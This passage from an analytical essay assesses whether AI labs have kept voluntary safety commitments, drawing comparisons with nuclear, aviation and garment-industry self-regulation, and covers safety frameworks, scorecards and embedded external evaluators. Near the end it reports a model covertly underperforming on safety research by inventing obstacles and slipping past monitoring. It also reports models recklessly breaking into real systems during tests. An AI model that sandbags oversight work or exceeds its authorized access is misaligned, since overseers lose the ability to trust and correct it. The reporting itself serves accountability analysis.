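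These figures can't show how much INPO contributed. Every company joined, so there is no comparison group, and the regulator was active throughout. INPO also missed at least one serious problem. In 2002, corrosion was found in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO blamed shortfalls in the plant's safety culture, which INPO's own teams were supposed to notice. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had not given any plant the lowest rating for over a decade, so Davis-Besse can't have had that rating in the years just before the corrosion was found.

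The response to Davis-Besse was more impressive. INPO sent recommendations to every American nuclear plant, every plant carried them out, and INPO teams then reviewed what each had done. If one lab found that its model could escape from a common type of test environment, a similar arrangement would get every other lab to check its own test environments.

Nuclear and chemical companies both had a shared reputation to protect, but self-regulation worked only in the nuclear industry, so a shared reputation can't be enough. King and Lenox think the difference is that INPO had penalties and "informed outsiders" behind it, meaning people who were independent of the firms and knew enough to judge them. They add that a trade association worried about its reputation can try to change public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. The role of informed outsiders also helps explain how INPO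 could succeed with confidential reports, although publishing results mattered in Cambodia's factories. The public can't see INPO's ratings, but an insurer can, and companies are encouraged to show them to the regulator. Labs could likewise show insurers and regulators test results that are too dangerous to publish.

Two other advantages of the nuclear industry may be harder for AI labs to copy. Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies when INPO began, although INPO reported that they continued to share information after some of them started to compete. Safer plants are also often more profitable, because every emergency shutdown stops electricity production. Some safety work at labs, such as guarding model weights against theft, is profitable in a similar way, but delaying a release to finish testing usually isn't.

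Labs also have no equivalent of the nuclear insurer. Trout proposes a mutual insurer that would cover a few major developers against catastrophes, but thinks it would probably need a government mandate. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* reports that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have instead asked regulators to let them exclude liabilities arising from businesses' use of AI tools.

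A wider comparison also supports having a regulator. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, get firms to comply, and then rated four options for AI labs. They considered compliance most likely under government-enforced standards and least likely under self-regulation, with an industry certification scheme only slightly better than self-regulation. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They also expected government standards to be the most burdensome for companies.

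### Lessons from aviation

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about voluntary action. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argue that industry groups can help make frontier AI safer by using the labs' own expertise and resources. They also see a role for government: five of their recommendations are for industry groups and two for national regulators.

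Aviation's most useful lesson for labs is probably about sharing information on accidents and near misses. An airline that learns of a fault on another airline's aircraft can fix its own before anyone dies. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish pilots for accidental violations they report promptly, which makes admitting a mistake safer than hiding it.

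Aviation companies must report certain occurrences and share information with one another and the authorities, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, so the system doesn't rely on goodwill alone. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, has named aviation and nuclear power as models, but acknowledges that frontier AI is still at an early stage in developing ways to share such information. A lab may worry that a rival will use its report to win customers. Competition doesn't have to prevent sharing, since airlines compete too, but regulators and decades of crashes pushed airlines to cooperate.

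### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Does it apply to AI labs? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors report fewer problems when the firm they inspect chooses and pays them | Yes | The incentive is the same in any industry |
| Firms keep promises that are easy to check better than vague ones | Yes | Labs also make both kinds |
| Membership of a program without penalties is weak evidence of good conduct | Yes | Responsible Care firms were also making promises about themselves |
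| Publishing results discourages backsliding | In part | Some AI test results are dangerous to publish, but an insurer or regulator could see them |
| Compliance lasts when it is profitable | In part | Security may pay for itself, but a delayed release usually doesn't |
| Disasters push firms into binding agreements | In part | An AI disaster might be impossible to repair |
| Buyers can make suppliers comply by threatening their orders | Mostly no | Few customers have that much power over a lab |
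| Workers' organizations can enforce promises | Mostly no | The public has no equivalent of a union |

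## Have AI labs kept their promises?

AI labs have mostly kept their promises to publish a document or set up a program, though sometimes late or only in the narrowest sense. The leading labs have rewritten the promises that could have forced them to stop work on a model. They have also taken a few expensive safety measures, at least one of which no promise clearly required.

### The White House commitments

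The labs that made promises to the White House in July 2023 set few deadlines, and nobody was responsible for checking their progress. Eight more companies made the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what all 16 companies had done.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to look for dangers. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company. They agreed 76% of the time and resolved their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

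The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be quite different from what they did. A lab that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a lab has good reason not to publish security details that could help attackers. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own. The 17% therefore shows that the public had little way of knowing whether the weights were protected, not that they were unprotected. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that a few labs did publish something about their security,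 so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

The scores can also be too generous. The companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got most of those points automatically. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse. Nike's audits were similarly weak because they rewarded good paperwork.

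The study also doesn't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so there is no way to tell how much of the 53% they would have done anyway.

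A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that, in the view of independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, most were technically meeting most of the commitments. But the commitment to reward outsiders who report problems with the companies' AI systems was worded loosely enough to let them exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had reward programs with this exclusion.

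The commitments also mentioned testing whether a model can copy itself, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. Meta replied that it tested for the ability to carry out cyberattacks unaided, which might be an early sign of the same danger.

### Safety frameworks due in February 2025

The Seoul commitments had a deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on February 10, 2025, and it seems to have prompted many of the companies to act. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a rush of publications around the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its existing one. This is better evidence that a promise changed what companies did than the White House scores are, because so many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few days by chance.

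METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows where the signatories stood at the end of 2025:

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

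IBM summarized its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight of the twenty companies. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, but so are companies from France, the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

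Companies that missed the deadline faced no obvious penalty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework more than a year after the deadline.

Companies that published on time did not always deliver what they had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the frameworks against the wording of the commitments. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part. *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* reported that xAI had published an eight-page draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development". That exempted every model xAI was selling or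 building. xAI also missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version, which it published that August.

It may be hard to hold a company even to a complete framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

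### Models released before their safety reports

Labs usually publish their test results for a new model in a safety report, known as a model card or system card. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised such reports for significant new models. In 2025, several labs published a report only after releasing the model, or did not publish one at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and published the safety report about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model, so before the report came out, users would have been exposed to any danger the tests had found.

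OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was "not a frontier model". This defense has some support in the July 2023 commitments, which, according to Wang and colleagues, covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4.1 was more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, but by 2025 other models had overtaken both. OpenAI therefore broke its promise if "current" means the frontier in July 2023, but not if it means the frontier when GPT-4.1 was released.

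xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report about six weeks later. It had not signed the White House commitments, but it had promised in Seoul to be open about how it handled severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied to critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Until the report appeared, outsiders had to take this on trust.

Google and OpenAI both defended themselves by disputing whether the promise covered the model yet, and each lab decided this for itself. A factory code leaves less room for this, because a sewing room is still a workplace even if the owner labels it experimental.

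A published report also can't show how carefully the lab did the tests. OpenAI squeezed its internal safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024, according to the Washington Post, as cited by Transformer. One insider recalled that staff planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful. The White House commitments set no minimum testing time, so OpenAI could rush the tests and still keep its promise to do them.

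### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, but every lab also wants more of it for products and training, so the pledge seemed like a significant sacrifice.

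The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised 20% and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips.

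OpenAI could argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that safety research by its other teams should count. Outsiders cannot easily test either argument because OpenAI did not promise to publish how much computing power it had in July 2023 or how much it has since used for safety research.

A number makes a promise easier to enforce only if someone outside the company can check it. In Florida's Fair Food Program, growers and workers could see whether tomato buyers had paid the amount they promised. OpenAI promised a percentage of a secret total, with no fixed schedule.

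Because OpenAI had fixed the amount in 2023, the pledge would also become a smaller share of its computing power as the company grew. If its computing power increased tenfold, the original 20% would come to 2% of the new total. If Fortune's account is right, OpenAI's managers were unwilling to provide even the fixed amount when product teams wanted the same chips.

### What happened to the promise to pause

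The most demanding promise a lab can make is to stop development, and the best-known example was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

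The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes it possible to follow that promise through each revision:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, and to test models at least every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards; allowed six months between tests; replaced preset tests with a broader argument that a model is safely below the threshold |
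| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help with state weapons programs; dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer required security against sophisticated insiders at the third level |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral promise to pause; added public safety goals and regular reports on risk |

Several of the early changes look reasonable. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted to falling short in four small ways, including finishing a round of tests three days late. It explained that a three-month limit led to rushed tests, and extended the limit to six months. The change may well have produced better tests, but the company also doubled its own time limit after missing a deadline.

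The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard on May 14, 2025, and began applying third-level safeguards to a new model about a week later. It argued that the main danger at this level came from many people getting around a model's restrictions, so a few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little risk. That could be correct, but outsiders can't be sure of Anthropic's motives because it decided the requirement was unnecessary just before it had to meet it.

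Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Tests gave unclear answers.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade other labs or governments to act.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that they would step in as models grew more dangerous, but politicians had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
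- **The later safeguards might be impossible for one company.** A RAND report had concluded that the strongest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if one lab paused while others carried on without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

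This argument has some merit. A pause by one lab might achieve very little if a rival released an equally dangerous model a month later. Anthropic also could have kept the wording of the old promise and quietly defined the later levels to be easy to meet. It mentioned that option and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

However, any lab that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument, and most labs probably think so. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before it had to pause to keep it, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused.

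Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly in the lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has that lead. If all its competitors at that level can already make such a case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. These are the situations in which a delay would hurt Anthropic's competitive position least. The new policy includes no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind. That is probably when a pause would hurt that position most, and when the public would most want to know what Anthropic will do.

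Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in. In his detailed critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also complains that the policy has no fixed check that a model must pass before release. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which any company can do without a policy.

Other labs have made similar changes. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition requires little if the other developer has hardly any safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had effectively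 voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its own.

If each lab promises to pause only if its competitors do, all of them can keep their promises without any of them pausing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute found that every such offer depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

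Clothing brands overcame a similar problem in Bangladesh by signing a joint agreement. The labs' conditional offers might be a first step toward such an agreement, but no lab has to do anything until someone organizes it.

Labs have also rewritten promises about weapons. According to Wildeford, Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also relaxed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

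### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the newest broad comparison of the labs. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. A score of 4.0 is an A, and anything much below 1 is a fail or close to it.

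| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The top three companies' grades barely changed, although all three had weakened or dropped a promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel raised its grade for Anthropic's safety framework from C+ to B− because the reviewers found the new version the most detailed of any. A framework can get a higher grade for clearer definitions and more reports even if it requires less of the company. Readers could not tell from the grades alone that the industry's best-known safety promise had disappeared between the two editions.

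The institute relies mostly on public information and can't verify what companies report about themselves. It also changed the panel slightly and added two indicators, so small differences between the editions mean little. The fall at xAI is probably too large for these changes to explain. Reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed risk threshold to a decision about release.

The graders are not neutral about AI either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not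 published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests.

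*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists an odd mix of signatories: the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. They can't all have wanted Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, so they mainly agree that Anthropic's image is misleading. Some also have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin, who signed, co-founded xAI, and Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who defended Grok 4, runs the Center for AI Safety.

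The charge that AI labs have quietly retreated from their safety pledges is largely correct, but "quietly" is unfair to Anthropic. The company documented its February rewrite better than most clothing brands have documented retreats from their labor codes. It announced the rewrite on its website, explained it at length and kept every older version online for comparison.

Anthropic never promised to stay out of the race to build self-improving AI, so that charge concerns its whole strategy rather than a broken promise. Anthropic defends the strategy with the same argument it gave for changing the policy, that the world is safer with a careful company at the front than with only careless ones. Whether that is true depends on how much safer Anthropic's models are and how much its presence speeds up other companies, and nobody has measured either.

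Anthropic and its critics also disagree about its influence on the law. The company counts new state laws that require safety frameworks among the successes of its policy, because they build on the same idea. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the statement, says that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its safety branding. Constantin reports that the center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic supported some bills and lobbied to weaken others.

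Anthropic has the best grades in the industry, and its rivals have weakened their promises too. The organizers singled it out because it presents itself as the safety company. They have a point, since a good reputation can attract money and talented staff whether or not the company keeps the promises behind it. King and Lenox had a similar worry about Responsible Care.

The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Anthropic's share sale still raised over $81 billion, the most ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. It might have raised more without the criticism, and the statement probably came too late to change many investors' plans. But if the main penalty for weakening a safety promise is a worse reputation, Anthropic doesn't seem to have been penalized much.

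Other critics doubt that the old policy protected people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms from existing chatbots, such as errors and fraud. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the change as the company dropping a "veneer of safety".

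### Safeguards and disclosures that cost something

Labs have kept some promises when doing so was expensive. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third-level safeguards, although it wasn't certain that its new model had crossed the threshold requiring them. The safeguards include separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. In a research paper earlier that year, Anthropic had found that one version of these programs added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. The version it put into use may have needed less, and the company later described the overall cost as reasonable. This was a real test of the policy, but a fairly mild one because the new model still went on sale.

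Anthropic gave up more in its dispute with the US military. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of its model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have compromised. But Anthropic had trouble tracking how the military used what it did supply. When journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

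In 2026 Anthropic also held its Mythos model back from general release. The model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in nearly every major operating system and browser. People had hoped safety frameworks would lead to decisions like this, but Anthropic's framework may not have caused this one. The table of risk thresholds in version 3.0 of the framework covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Managers apparently restricted the model because they thought it dangerous, and they might have done the same with no policy at all. The decision is encouraging evidence about those managers, but it is weak evidence about whether the promise changed what the company did.

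Under the new policy, Anthropic had met two of its public safety goals by April 2026: it had launched several ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. These goals were not very demanding, since launching a project is easier than completing one. The risk reports are more impressive. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed two problems that few outsiders could have discovered. It had mistakenly trained a model directly on examples of misbehavior, and AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

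Anthropic published another unflattering account in September 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In four cases, its models had broken into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic could have blamed only the setup error, but it concluded that the models had behaved badly because they discounted signs that the systems were real and recklessly continued. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. This disclosure was perhaps less voluntary than the August one, since the affected organizations might have discovered the break-ins themselves and some state laws now require labs to report serious incidents.

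OpenAI had less outside pressure to publish *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* in November 2026. Its staff had noticed the GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they used it for safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as work to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had mostly missed the problem and that it had not found the exact cause.

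These reports are evidence of good faith, because a company that wanted only to look safe would have kept them to itself. But outsiders see only the findings that a lab decides to release, so the reports can't show how much the labs leave out. A brand that publishes its worst audit may likewise have withheld others.

OpenAI's finding also raises a problem that factory codes never had. Labs increasingly use their models to do safety research. If a model does that work badly and the monitoring doesn't catch it, a lab could break a promise to test thoroughly without anyone at the company knowing.

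## Can outside evaluators of AI labs stay independent?

Outside evaluators criticized AI labs publicly in 2026, so they aren't simply telling the labs what they want to hear. But the labs choose the evaluators, decide what evaluators can see, and can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports. Evidence from factories suggests that this much control over auditors tends to make their reports more lenient.

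### Who tests the models

Governments, nonprofits and companies all evaluate frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need a lab's money, but it has generally needed a lab's cooperation to get early access to its models. METR, the nonprofit that keeps the list of safety frameworks, studies what models can do and whether their developers can control them. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is covertly working against its developers. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes their internal workings.

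The labs used to set stricter terms. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the groups could not always publish freely. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested an open-weight model for misuse, OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. As late as October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to older terms that let Anthropic veto all of it. Anthropic made no redactions, but this is only mildly reassuring, because an evaluator who knows the lab can block a report has a reason to soften it beforehand.

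In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests can also miss dangers from models that a lab uses internally, and gaps in the lab's own procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use.

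Apollo proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access inside a lab. Apollo wanted that role for itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

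| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four groups and must approve Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies office space, equipment and use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies office space, equipment and computing |
| What can they see? | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff, agreed separately with each group |
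| Who can redact or delay? | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Who can end it? | Probably Anthropic, since the access is voluntary | The Apollo and Transluce pilots end after months or weeks, and OpenAI need not extend them |

Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides which information falls into the categories it can redact. A category such as "commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal, so who interprets the categories may matter as much as what they are. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

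OpenAI gave each group a narrower job. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the methods meant to control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

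Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way to learn about. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's managers will see them.

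Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's recent interest in buying Goodfire makes it an odd choice of independent assessor, though turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

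It isn't clear what would happen if a lab became dissatisfied with its evaluators. A month before Anthropic announced the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The terms limit Anthropic's control over what METR publishes but don't give METR a legal right to stay on as an evaluator. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

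### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows what embedded access can add and how much a lab can still keep from the public. Between August 12 and October 29, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

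The public can read that conclusion but can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate worry, especially if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

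METR was allowed to disclose that there had been redactions and to list the main kinds of missing evidence. This is an improvement on a typical social audit, where a reader may not know that anything is missing.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

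Anthropic's public wording was technically accurate, but 1.97 is so close to two that "not yet" gave readers the wrong impression. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Talking to OpenAI's employees

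OpenAI limits which employees its assessors can speak to. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

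Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved group.

OpenAI has some reason to require confirmation, since an employee may be wrong or repeating gossip. But the rule on approved staff makes it hard for a worried employee to speak in confidence. Florida's tomato pickers are better protected, because auditors interview so many of them that a manager can't easily tell who complained.

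By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, readers can't tell whether a report of "no evidence of subversion" is good news until they know which evidence Apollo could look for.

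That October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which may also affect whether employees are willing to talk. The Associated Press reported the two sides' very different accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

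The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how communication with METR was handled, but that talking to METR was part of the job. NPR confirms that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

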